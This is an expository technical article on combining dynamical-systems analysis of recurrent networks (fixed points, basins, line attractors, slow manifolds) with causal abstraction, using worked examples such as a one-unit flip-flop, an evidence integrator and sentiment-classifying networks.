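# Attractor basins and slow manifolds as high-level variables in causal abstraction

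## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and what causal abstraction asks of them

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is all the network keeps of what it read earlier. Research based on dynamical systems theory describes a trained network by where its hidden state comes to rest. Causal abstraction sets conditions under which a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of a complicated system. The two approaches can be combined if a resting state, or the region of states that lead to it, can serve as a variable in such an algorithm. No published paper appears to set out this combination in full.

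### The hidden state and its flow

Write h for the hidden state, a vector with one number per unit of the network, and x for the input. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, put every recurrent architecture into the same form:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here F is the arithmetic the trained weights perform. Each possible h is a point in a state space with one dimension per network unit. For a given input, F assigns every point an arrow showing where that state moves next, and this field of arrows is the flow. *Reconstructing Computational Dynamics from Neural Measurements with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Durstewitz, Koppe and Thurm, 2023) explains that each point has exactly one direction of movement. The starting point therefore determines the whole later path while the input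 stays constant.

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, so F(h, x) = h. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest attractor is a single stable fixed point, but some attractors are loops or chaotic sets. An attractor's basin of attraction contains every state that eventually flows to it if the input stays constant.

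A one-bit flip-flop shows all of this with a single unit. It receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1, with zeros in between, and its output must show the sign of the last pulse. The following update does the job (tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1):

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + 3x(t))

With no input, the unit has three fixed points, at about 0.96, −0.96 and 0. From 0.5, it moves to 0.76, then 0.91, then 0.95. Every positive state converges to 0.96 and every negative state to −0.96, so the two basins are the two halves of the number line, with the boundary at 0. If a pulse of +1 arrives while the unit is at −0.96, the unit moves across the boundary to 0.80 and then settles at the positive attractor. A pulse half that size moves it only to −0.39, and it returns to −0.96.

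One can picture the network's state as a ball in a landscape of two valleys with a ridge between them. This picture is exact for networks with symmetric connection weights, since Khona and Fiete note that these networks have an energy function and their state moves downhill on it. Networks with asymmetric weights can cycle forever, which a ball rolling downhill cannot do.

The other example to keep in mind is an evidence integrator, which keeps a running sum of its inputs. Give it two units, a and b:

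a(t+1) = a(t) + x(t)
b(t+1) = ½b(t) + x(t)

After the inputs 2, −1 and 4, the state is a = 5, b = 4. If the inputs then stop, b halves at every step while a stays at 5. Every state with b = 0 is a resting state, so the resting states form a continuous line, called a line attractor. The position along this line stores a number. The ball is now in a trough with a level floor. It rolls quickly down the side and stays wherever it lands along the floor. All states with a = 5 settle to the same point on the line, and together they form one stable fibre.

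An exact line of fixed points is hard to maintain. If the first rule becomes a(t+1) = 0.99a(t) + x(t), a stored 5 decays to 2.5 after 69 steps without input, and the only remaining fixed point is at zero. The line b = 0 is now a slow manifold, a curve or surface that states reach quickly and then drift along slowly. Khona and Fiete point out more generally that in networks of near-linear units, the feedback must cancel the decay precisely, which takes fine tuning. Continuous attractors that rest on a symmetry of the weights avoid this requirement, but if enough damage to the symmetry accumulates, the continuum breaks up into separate resting states.

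### Finding where a trained network rests

Nobody can read the fixed points of a thousand-unit network off its equations. The standard remedy goes back to Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, who turned the search into a minimisation. For the update rule above, their quantity is

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

which is half the squared speed of the hidden state. It is zero at fixed points and nowhere else, and it is small at slow points. The procedure takes many hidden states from runs of the task and lets an optimiser slide each of them towards a low value of q.

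Running the network until it stops would be easier, but that finds only attractors. Running it backwards finds repellers, which push states away in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, which attract along most directions and repel along a few. Saddles matter here because the states that flow into a saddle between two attractors can form the boundary between their basins. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) uses this to trace basin boundaries in trained networks.

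The network can be linearised near a fixed point, where each step approximately multiplies a small displacement by the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F with respect to h. A displacement along an eigenvector shrinks if the eigenvalue λ has magnitude below 1 and grows if the magnitude is above 1. When the magnitude is near 1, the displacement persists for roughly |1/ln|λ|| steps, so an eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a memory of about a hundred steps. In the flip-flop, the single eigenvalue is 2 at the ridge and about 0.17 at each attractor. In the level integrator, the eigenvalues are 1 and ½ everywhere.

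The usual justification for linearising a network around a fixed point, given for instance in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), is the Hartman–Grobman theorem. Under this theorem, a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a hyperbolic fixed point, which in discrete time is one where no eigenvalue of the Jacobian has magnitude exactly 1. The flip-flop's fixed points are hyperbolic, but points on a line attractor never are, because the eigenvalue along the line is 1. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for integrators, and their linear approximations need to be checked against the network itself.

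Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a 1,000-unit network trained as a three-bit flip-flop. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To test whether the saddles played a role in the computation, they increased the size of a single input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. The hidden state's path passed closer to a saddle with each step until it switched to the new memory. This is a small causal experiment, although it varied the input rather than the hidden state.

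A network they trained to average the last two pulses was less tidy. Ideally, it would store the two numbers on a plane of fixed points. The trained network instead had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with just two true fixed points. Drift across the sheet was so slow that they simulated 1,000 seconds to show it, compared with about 30 seconds for an ordinary trial.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a similar structure in networks trained on real text to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. For each architecture, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. Favourable words pushed the state one way along the curve and unfavourable words pushed it the other way, so the network integrated evidence as it read. In the network they describe in most detail, trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode lasted around 1,000 steps and the average review was about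 175 words long, so the state decayed slowly enough to retain evidence across a typical review.

The technique is still in use. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for inferring neural dynamics from recordings, uses a version of it to check whether the inferred dynamics have the right fixed points. There is also some evidence that the fixed points are not an accident of one training run. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task differ widely in their weights but have the same fixed-point topology. An algorithmic description should likewise survive retraining. But we can't tell from a map of fixed points alone what would happen if someone changed the stored value.

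### Causal models and the abstraction map

Causal models are designed for that kind of question. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable from the others. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, and everything that depends on the variable then takes new values.

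A neural network already fits this definition, with its units as the variables. In a recurrent network, each unit gets a separate variable at each time step, and F supplies the mechanisms. This model is exact, but hardly anyone can learn much from reading it. Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a much smaller model describes the same causal system.

The link between the two is the abstraction map, written τ. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines it as a function from the hidden states of a network to the states of an algorithm. A second map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. With L for the network and H for the algorithm, the algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

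τ(outcome of L under i) = outcome of H under ω(i)

We must get the same answer whether we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. This condition is strict because it covers interventions as well as undisturbed runs, and many algorithms agree with a network when no one intervenes.

In the most common kind of abstraction, each high-level variable corresponds to a separate group of low-level ones. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such correspondence breaks down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Merging values will matter most for basins. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson caused a particular peck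 wrongly suggests that the bird would not have pecked at scarlet. The better variable has the value "red" and ignores the shade. Likewise, in the one-unit flip-flop, 0.91 and 0.95 can be merged into one value because both represent the same stored bit.

### One swap, worked by hand

The usual test of a proposed abstraction is the interchange intervention, or swap, which replaces part of the internal state in one run with its value from another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S₁ = x + y, carries z along separately as w, and then outputs S₁ + w. Under this hypothesis, some location L₁ inside the network holds S₁.

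On the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes S₁ = 3 and w = 3 and outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes S₁ = 9 and outputs 15. We then run the base input again but set S₁ to 9, its value in the source run. The third number is still 3, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

We then do the same to the network by recording the activity at L₁ during the source run, writing it into L₁ during the base run, and letting the rest of the computation proceed. An output of 12 is evidence for the hypothesis, because neither input has 12 as its own answer and the network cannot produce it by repeating either run. An output of 6 would suggest that the network does not use L₁ for the sum at all, and an output of 15 would suggest that the source's third number was transferred along with the other two.

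A probe, a small model trained to predict S₁ from the activity at L₁, gives weaker evidence because it can detect information that the network never uses. The 2021 paper shows this with a network built to demonstrate it.

One successful swap is weak evidence, so researchers run many and measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network behaves as the high-level model predicts. If x, y and z are digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source. A network that gives the predicted output on 900,000 of those pairs has an IIA of 90 per cent. When base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

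A network can have perfect accuracy on its task and imperfect IIA, as an explainer from the Stanford AI Lab points out. In the addition example, suppose the network actually adds y and z first and keeps x by itself at L₁. It still gets every sum right, but the swap above now produces 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, where the hypothesis predicts 12. Over all pairs, the prediction is correct only when base and source have the same y, which happens one time in ten.

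### Regions and variables

The algorithms to look for in the two small networks are obvious. The flip-flop should have a two-valued variable that takes the sign of any pulse and otherwise keeps its value. The integrator should have a numerical variable to which each input adds. The obvious candidates for τ are the basin label for the flip-flop and the position along the line for the integrator. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a system's implementing a computation means that the computation is a causal abstraction of the system. On that view, calling the flip-flop network a one-bit memory commits one to the existence of a τ that makes the memory a causal abstraction of the network.

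Geiger and colleagues come close to such a case with bubble sort, which passes over a list repeatedly, swapping adjacent items that are out of order, until nothing changes. They merge the whole history of each position in the list into one variable, then replace each history with the value at which it settles. A basin label does very nearly the same thing to a trajectory. The resulting model maps an unsorted list directly to a sorted one, without the intermediate passes.

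Unlike bubble sort, which receives its list once, a recurrent network keeps receiving input, often before it has settled, so its variables have to update correctly at every step. A basin is also a region of the whole state space rather than a group of units that could be copied from one run to another, and every unit may help determine whether a state lies inside it. Causal abstraction describes a system in terms of variables and mechanisms, so the question is whether the regions and directions of flow in a dynamical account can supply those variables.

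## When a summary of the hidden state is a causal variable over time

Suppose τ reduces each hidden state to a short summary, such as a basin label or a position along a line. A causal model of the network over time then needs its own update rule, written G, which computes the next summary from the present summary and the input. The network and the model agree if

τ(F(h, x)) = G(τ(h), x)

for every hidden state h and input x under consideration. This condition is step consistency. On the left, the network takes a step and τ summarises the result. On the right, τ summarises first and the high-level model takes the step. The equation can hold only if any two states with the same summary still share a summary one step later, whatever the input.

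The integrator passes if τ(a, b) = a, because G then adds the input to a. The sum a + b would fail because the states (5, 0) and (0, 5) both have the sum 5, but after one step without input their sums are 5 and 2.5.

The flip-flop satisfies step consistency if τ maps h to its sign. A pulse of +1 makes every state between −1 and 1 positive, a pulse of −1 makes every state negative, and zero input preserves the sign. Smaller pulses can break this. A pulse of +½ moves a unit from −0.5 to 0.46 but leaves a unit at −0.96 negative, so two states with the same label receive the same input and end up with different labels. Step consistency therefore depends on the range of inputs as well as the network.

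### Why checking one step is enough

An elementary induction connects this one-step condition to swaps. Suppose a researcher overwrites the hidden state at step t with some state h′ and makes the matching change in the high-level model by setting its variable z(t) to τ(h′). Network and model agree at step t by construction. If they agree at some later step s, so that τ(h(s)) = z(s), then

τ(h(s+1)) = τ(F(h(s), x(s))) = G(τ(h(s)), x(s)) = G(z(s), x(s)) = z(s+1)

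and they agree at step s+1 too. They therefore agree at every later step. A second swap just restarts the argument from the moment it happens.

The argument covers a swap only if the inserted state belongs to the set of states for which the equation holds, and F keeps states in that set. If τ has several components, a swap meant to change one must leave the others at their base-run values. The network's output must also depend only on the summary, because interchange intervention accuracy is measured on outputs.

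If every state in the set may be inserted, step consistency is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose two states share a summary, but some input sends them to different summaries. Inserting either state is the same high-level intervention, but the results differ, and G can predict at most one of them.

A system with four states and no input shows both outcomes. Its update rule is

0 → 0, 1 → 0, 2 → 3, 3 → 3

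The grouping {0, 1} and {2, 3} passes because G maps each group into itself and so leaves the label unchanged. These groups are the basins of the two fixed points, 0 and 3.

If we now group the states as {0, 1, 2} and {3}, with the labels L and R, state 0 keeps the label L, but state 2 moves to 3 and takes the label R. When the base run is resting at 3, we can swap in the label L from a source run. The label then stays L permanently if the source was at 0 or 1, but returns to R one step later if the source was at 2. The rule "L stays L" correctly predicts two of these three swaps, and no rule based only on the label predicts all three.

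Passing is a weak requirement by itself, since nine of the fifteen ways to divide four states into groups pass, including the one that puts every state in a single group. The grouping {0, 3}, {1, 2} also passes, although it records only whether the system is at rest, not where. Requiring the summary to determine the system's output narrows the choice. If the system outputs "low" from 0 and 1 and "high" from 2 and 3, the summary has to separate {0, 1} from {2, 3}, and the basin label is the coarsest summary that does.

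### What the published definitions require

The general condition that links τ to ω, the map between interventions, applies to any two causal models, whether or not they involve time. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced it as "exact transformation" in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) and stated it for probability distributions of outcomes.

ω must also reach every high-level intervention and preserve order. For example, overwriting the hidden state at steps 3 and 7 extends overwriting it at step 3 alone, so the high-level intervention for the pair must extend the one for step 3. A step-consistent summary meets all these requirements if the allowed interventions replace the whole hidden state at chosen steps. ω then turns "set h(t) to h′" into "set z(t) to τ(h′)", and the rest follows by induction.

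Rubenstein and colleagues also proved a theorem about systems that converge to an equilibrium, which may appear to apply directly to basins. They take a linear process with a random but constant input, allow interventions that hold some variables fixed for all time, and let τ be the state the process converges to. A model that relates only the equilibrium values is then an exact transformation of the process.

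However, the theorem assumes that the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has only one fixed point and therefore one basin, so the basin label has only one possible value and stores no information. For example, with x held at 1, the integrator's second unit, b(t+1) = ½b(t) + x(t), approaches 2 from every starting point, so the effect of any swap fades. The theorem doesn't cover the flip-flop, whose resting state depends on where it started.

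Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that exact transformation is too permissive. If two unrelated models allow no interventions and each has a single possible set of background conditions, then each has only one outcome. τ can map every state of one model to the other's outcome, so each model counts as an exact transformation of the other. Their stricter notion, τ-abstraction, must hold under all background conditions, and τ must map at least one low-level state to each high-level state.

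It also removes the freedom to choose ω. A low-level intervention translates to "set z to 1" only if τ maps the low-level states it leaves possible to all the high-level states with z = 1 and to no others.

This causes a problem when high-level variables depend on the same low-level variables. In one example, the low-level variables are an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass still allows every combination of energies, because velocity and height can vary. It therefore translates to no intervention on the energies, even though it may change both of them in a particular case. The abstraction works if the only allowed interventions set all three low-level variables together.

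Basin labels have the same problem. Overwriting one unit out of a thousand may leave every label possible, and so count as no intervention on the label, yet it may also push the state into another basin. Allowing only interventions that replace the whole hidden state avoids this, and under that restriction a step-consistent label is a τ-abstraction. Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if it needs no such restriction, and constructive if it is strong and each high-level variable has its own separate cluster of low-level variables.

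Time causes a further difficulty, because "the value of X" can refer to one moment or to a long stretch. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, study a process in which X influences Y but not the reverse:

X(t+1) = αX(t) + noise
Y(t+1) = βX(t) + γY(t) + noise

When α = γ = ½ and β = 1, a difference of 1 in X at some moment in the undisturbed process goes with an average difference of about 0.67 in Y at the same moment. But holding X higher by 1 for all time raises Y by 2. No single equation from X to Y gives both numbers, because the intervention changes X at every moment, while the observation compares values of X at only one.

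They instead take the weighted sum X(t−1) + ½X(t−2) + ¼X(t−3) + … as the cause. Any intervention on the X series affects Y(t) only through this sum. The unit b in the integrator computes the same kind of sum from its inputs. After 2, −1 and 4, it holds 4 − ½ + ½ = 4. Input histories with equal weighted sums leave b at the same value, and which of them occurred makes no difference to b's later values. So the hidden state already summarises the input history, and τ summarises the hidden state further.

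### Summaries that predict themselves

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) define two ways a summary can contain everything that matters to its own future. A summary is informationally closed if the full past of the system predicts the summary's future no better than the summary's own past does. To define causal closure, they group the summary's histories by the futures they lead to for the summary, then group the full system's histories in the same way. The summary is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, which means that every distinction that affects the summary's future is visible in the summary itself.

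Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. They add that causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if the system is fully observed. An artificial network can meet this condition because a researcher can record every unit.

Closure still guarantees less than step consistency, because predicting a closed summary may require its past values as well as its present one. Suppose a system cycles through the states a → b → c → a, with a and b labeled P and c labeled Q. The labels run P, P, Q, P, P, Q, and a few of them are enough to predict all the rest, so the label is closed. But it isn't step-consistent, because a swap that sets the present label to P might insert either a or b, and the next label is P after a and Q after b.

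Closure also depends on which states occur. The theory assumes that the statistics of the process stay the same over time. In the four-state map, such a process never visits state 1 or 2, because no state leads to them, so the faulty grouping {0, 1, 2}, {3} is closed for that process. But a swap can still insert state 2, and then the prediction fails.

Strong lumpability is the notion from this literature that does carry over to swaps. A grouping of states is strongly lumpable if all states in a group have the same probabilities of moving to each group, regardless of how the process started. For a deterministic network under a given input, this is step consistency. Rosas and colleagues show that strong lumpability implies causal closure, and they illustrate it with gas molecules that hop at random between two chambers. The number of molecules in the left chamber predicts later numbers as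 well as possible, so knowing which molecules they are doesn't help.

They also analyse a Hopfield network, a recurrent network that stores patterns of +1s and −1s as attractors. The overlap with a stored pattern measures how closely the current state resembles it. If 90 of 100 units match, the overlap is 0.8. The weights make each unit's input depend on the current state only through the overlaps, so the list of overlaps is closed. If the updates are deterministic, the overlaps also determine the next state and therefore the attractor the network will reach. In this network, a few numbers can provably replace the full state. But the proof uses an explicit formula that builds the weights from the patterns, and training a network by gradient descent doesn't provide such a formula.

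Basin labels are closed for a simpler reason as long as the input stays constant. If h flows to an attractor, F(h) flows to the same attractor, so the label never changes. Rosas and colleagues prove that any such conserved quantity is informationally closed. The update rule G then only copies the label, so a meaningful test of a basin label has to change the input. Rosas and colleagues also point out that a component of independent noise is closed, so closure alone does not show that a summary takes part in a computation.

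### Labels that depend on every unit

Constructive abstraction assigns separate units to separate variables. If a network stores only one label, all the units can be assigned to it, but with two labels there may be no way to divide the units between them.

Suppose two units, h₁ and h₂, store two bits. Bit A is the sign of h₁ + h₂, and bit B is the sign of h₁ − h₂. The base state is (0.3, 0.1), where both bits are positive, and the source state is (−0.4, −0.2), where both are negative. Copying h₁ from source to base gives (−0.4, 0.1), which makes both bits negative. Copying h₂ instead gives (0.3, −0.2), which leaves both positive. Copying both units transfers both bits, so no choice of units transfers A alone.

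The swap is easy in the coordinates u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₁ − h₂. The base is now (0.4, 0.2) and the source is (−0.6, −0.2). Replacing u and keeping v gives (−0.6, 0.2), which is (−0.2, −0.4) in the original coordinates (h₁, h₂). Bit A is negative, as in the source, and bit B is still positive.

Geiger and colleagues call the earlier theory's ban on overlapping clusters a shortcoming. To remove it, they first describe the low-level model in new coordinates y = T(h), where T is invertible. The update in these coordinates is T(F(T⁻¹(y), x)), which converts y back to the original units, runs the network and converts the result to the new coordinates. They prove that such a redescription is always an exact transformation. They then divide the new coordinates into clusters.

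Their worked example is a rotation by 20 degrees. If a basin boundary is curved, a rotation may not separate two labels, and T then has to be nonlinear. In the one-unit flip-flop, the sign and absolute value of h can serve as coordinates, except at the boundary, where h = 0. Swapping the sign and keeping the absolute value changes 0.9 to −0.9.

A change of coordinates keeps all the information, but merging values afterwards loses some. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which y = x + 2, x is 0 or 1, and τ merges the two values of x. The merged value doesn't determine whether y is 2 or 3, so no high-level rule can compute y from it. Step consistency therefore still needs checking after the coordinate change. The choice of T should also be restricted, because a researcher who can use any map can make almost any algorithm fit.

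### Does a basin label describe the future?

One might object that a basin label describes where the network will be later, so it cannot cause what the network does now.

Once the weights and the input are fixed, the present state h determines which attractor the network will reach, so the basin label is a function of h. This is true even if running the network forward is the only practical way to calculate the label. In the flip-flop, no forward run is necessary because the label is the sign of h.

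A state's label also doesn't change if later input sends the network to a different attractor. Suppose the flip-flop is at −0.96 and a pulse of +1 then takes it to the positive attractor. Its label before the pulse was still negative, because the label depends on where the unit would have settled with no further pulses. The label describes a disposition of the present state, like the fragility of a glass that is never dropped.

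The objection does hold for a different definition. If the label at step t were the attractor that the run actually reached, a pulse at step t+5 could change the label at step t, and the effect would come before its cause. A basin label therefore needs a reference input, such as zero, that is the same for every run. Noise is a more serious complication because, if the network's updates are random, the present state determines only the probability of reaching each attractor, which may be far from 0 or 1 near a boundary.

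### Many states for one intervention

The instruction "set the label to positive" fits more than one hidden state. In the flip-flop, 0.01 and 0.96 both qualify. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, argue that interventions on coarse-grained variables are in general ill-defined because many different low-level changes amount to the same high-level change.

Research on cholesterol shows this problem in practice. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease in some trials and reduced it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types with opposite effects on the heart. A diet can raise the total by raising either type, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease.

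Janzing and Garrido Mejia construct a case in which even the direction of causation is unclear. X₁ causes Y₁, and Y₂ causes X₂. Let X be the average of X₁ and X₂, and Y the average of Y₁ and Y₂. Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that X causes Y, while someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will conclude the reverse. Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that the causal direction depends on the available actions as well as on the system.

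In a recurrent network, causation runs from h(t) to h(t+1), because each state produces the next. It is still ambiguous which state to insert when setting a label, but under step consistency the choice doesn't affect later labels. With full-size pulses, 0.01 and 0.96 have the same label at every later step. After a pulse of −½, however, a unit that started at 0.96 is still positive, while one that started at 0.01 is negative. "Set the label to positive" then has two different effects, depending on the state inserted, just as "raise total cholesterol" does.

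Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that the coarse variables people discuss in real life satisfy any useful consistency condition, even a weak one. For instance, a household can cut its electricity use this hour by not starting the dishwasher, but the effect on later hours depends on whether someone washes up by hand or starts the machine later. Their doubt is reasonable for households and economies, where nobody can try every way of making the change. In a network, a researcher can insert many states with the same label, including some far from any attractor, and check whether the later labels and outputs agree. If they agree for most states but not all, the label may still be an approximate abstraction.

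## Position along a line attractor as a continuous variable

A position along a line attractor can store any number within a range, whereas a basin label has only a few possible values. A standard example is the brain circuit that holds the eyes still between movements. In the models from *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, each eye position corresponds to a different point on a line of stable firing patterns.

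The stored number is better defined as the point where the hidden state would settle if input stopped than as the state's current coordinate along the line. The two are the same once the state has reached the line, but before then the coordinate may still change without new input. The basin label is defined the same way, as the attractor the state would reach.

### Where a state settles

In the earlier integrator, units a and b did not affect each other, so a was both the present coordinate and the final one. In most networks, the units do affect each other. From here on, let x and y be the activities of two units, so that h = (x, y), and let u be the input. Without input, the units follow

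x(t+1) = x(t) + ½y(t)
y(t+1) = ½y(t)

Every state with y = 0 is at rest, so the line attractor is the x-axis. From (0, 4), the network moves to (2, 2), then (3, 1), then (3.5, 0.5), and approaches (4, 0). At each step, y loses half its value and x gains that amount, so x + y never changes. A state (x, y) therefore settles at (x + y, 0).

The coordinate x fails step consistency. The states (0, 0) and (0, 4) both have x = 0, but one step later the first still has x = 0 and the second has x = 2. The sum x + y is step-consistent, and without input its update rule leaves it unchanged.

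All states with the same sum form one stable fibre. The fibres are slanted lines that cross the attractor at 45 degrees, whereas in the earlier integrator they crossed it at right angles. The slant matters because researchers often find a line attractor with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and then project each state perpendicularly onto the line. This projection gives 0 for the state (0, 4), but the network is storing 4.

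### The direction of the line and the value on it

The same calculation works for a linear network of any size. The update is h(t+1) = Ah(t), where A is a matrix whose rows in the example are (1, ½) and (0, ½). A right eigenvector r satisfies Ar = λr, so the update multiplies any state along the direction r by λ. A left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓᵀA = λℓᵀ, so the update multiplies ℓ·h, a weighted sum of the units, by λ.

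For the eigenvalue 1, the example's right eigenvector r = (1, 0) gives the direction of the line, and its left eigenvector ℓ = (1, 1) gives the stored value, ℓ·h = x + y.

To see why this holds in general, suppose one eigenvalue is 1, all the others have magnitude below 1, and A has a full set of eigenvectors. Scale them so that ℓₐ·rₐ = 1 for each eigenvalue λₐ. Any state is then a sum of right eigenvectors, with the left eigenvectors giving the amounts:

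h = Σ (ℓₐ·h) rₐ

After k steps without input, each term has been multiplied by its eigenvalue k times:

Aᵏh = Σ λₐᵏ (ℓₐ·h) rₐ

Every term shrinks to zero except the one with eigenvalue 1, so the state settles at (ℓ·h)r. In the example, (x, y) splits into (x + y)(1, 0) + y(−1, 1), and the second part halves at every step.

The abstraction map is therefore τ(h) = ℓ·h, and a stable fibre is the set of states that share a value of ℓ·h. In a network of 1,000 units, each fibre has 999 dimensions, so the hidden state can vary in 999 independent directions without changing the stored number. If A is symmetric, ℓ and r point the same way and perpendicular projection is correct, but training does not generally produce symmetric weights.

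Step consistency alone nearly determines ℓ. If a candidate summary is a weighted sum w·h, two states that differ by d have the same summary when w·d = 0, and one step later their summaries differ by w·Ad. This difference is zero for every such d only if w is a left eigenvector of A. Apart from rescaling, the example has two left eigenvectors, which give the summaries x + y and y. The second is also a valid variable, but it halves at each step and so fades within a few steps.

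### Adding the evidence

Now let the input at each step add a vector u(t) to the state, so that h(t+1) = Ah(t) + u(t). Multiplying both sides by ℓ gives

ℓ·h(t+1) = ℓ·h(t) + ℓ·u(t)

The high-level rule, "add the evidence", is z(t+1) = z(t) + ℓ·u(t), where z is the stored value. It holds exactly at every step, however far the state is from the line.

In the example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both add 1 to the stored value, even though the second is perpendicular to the line. The input (1, −1) adds nothing. If it arrives while the network is at (0, 0), x jumps to 1 and then falls back through ½ and ¼ towards 0.

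Neuroscientists call ℓ the selection vector because it determines how much of each input the network retains. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) derive the same result in continuous time, where the eigenvalue for the line is 0 instead of 1. After a brief input i pushes the state off the line, the transients decay and the state comes to rest at a distance s·i from where it started, where s is the selection vector. Pagan, Tang and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work, including a study of monkeys by Mante and colleagues.

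Pagan and colleagues, who recorded from rats judging trains of sounds, point out that the direction of the line is easy to estimate from recordings, but researchers can't observe the selection vector ℓ directly. States near the line are enough to show its direction, whereas ℓ depends on what happens to states off the line. In an artificial network, researchers can calculate both from the Jacobian. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* describes trained networks in these terms, with right eigenvectors defining the line and left eigenvectors determining which inputs move the state along it.

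The output may still depend on more than the stored value. For example, if the network's output is x, then just after the input (0, 4) the output is still 0, although the stored value is already 4. The output equals the stored value only once the state has settled.

### Line attractors in sentiment networks

A trained network is nonlinear, so ℓ and r can differ between fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated both at every fixed point they found in their review-reading networks. They trained four architectures on three datasets, the smallest with about 12,000 sentences from film reviews and the largest with 500,000 Yelp reviews. In the network they describe in most detail, two or three principal components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden state.

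To a linear approximation, a word first displaces the state by Jx, where x here stands for the word and J is the Jacobian of F with respect to the input. The lasting displacement is (ℓ·Jx)r. Across the fixed points, the sign of ℓ·Jx separated favourable from unfavourable words, and neutral words gave values near zero. The direction r also aligned with the curve of fixed points far better than random directions did.

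This evidence partly supports a causal abstraction. The Jacobians give the effect that a small displacement of the state would have, which correlations would not. The researchers also started the network from states it had visited, ran it without input, and found that its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. But they did not move the state along the curve and check whether the network's output changed as predicted.

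The linear approximation is also only local. Its error was about 10 per cent for a single step, and the errors accumulated over a review, so the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3 percentage points of the original's accuracy, so the task itself needs little nonlinearity. The problem is that a value calculated with the ℓ from one fixed point is not an exact summary along the whole curve.

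A second limitation concerns word order. If a network only added up words, "not good" would count as favourable. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that shuffling the words of each review lowered their best network's accuracy by about 4 per cent, close to that of a model that ignores word order.

To find out how a network handles negation, they first trained one on an artificial language. Its ordinary words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. "Not" pushed the network's state away from the line instead of along it, and the displacement lasted as long as the negation did.

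Position along the line therefore fails step consistency in this network. Suppose one state is resting at position 3, and another would also settle at 3 but "not" has just displaced it. If the next word is "good", which is worth 1, the first state moves to 4 and the second to 2.

Adding a few more variables largely repairs the abstraction. The high-level model then has one lasting variable for the sentiment so far and a few short-lived variables that alter what the next words add to it. In the network trained on Yelp reviews, two dimensions explained 96.2 per cent of the variance in the displacements that modifying words caused, and these displacements faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo modelled the network's changed response to later words with one, two or three such fading variables, which captured 83, 96 and 98 per cent of the variation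 respectively.

They also built simple word-counting models with these features. On Yelp reviews, plain word counting was 93.57 per cent accurate, compared with 95.63 per cent for their best extended model and 95.84 per cent for the recurrent network. This is good evidence that the extra variables help with the task, but not that the network uses them, since two systems can be equally accurate for different reasons.

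At every step, the intervention removed the part of the hidden state that lay in the dimensions used by modifying words. The network kept adding up sentiment but lost its ability to handle "not" and "extremely", and its accuracy fell to about the level it had reached on shuffled text. Removing random dimensions instead had a negligible effect. This shows that the short-lived variables cause the changes in how the network treats later words. It is weaker evidence about the running sentiment total, because the intervention deliberately left that alone.

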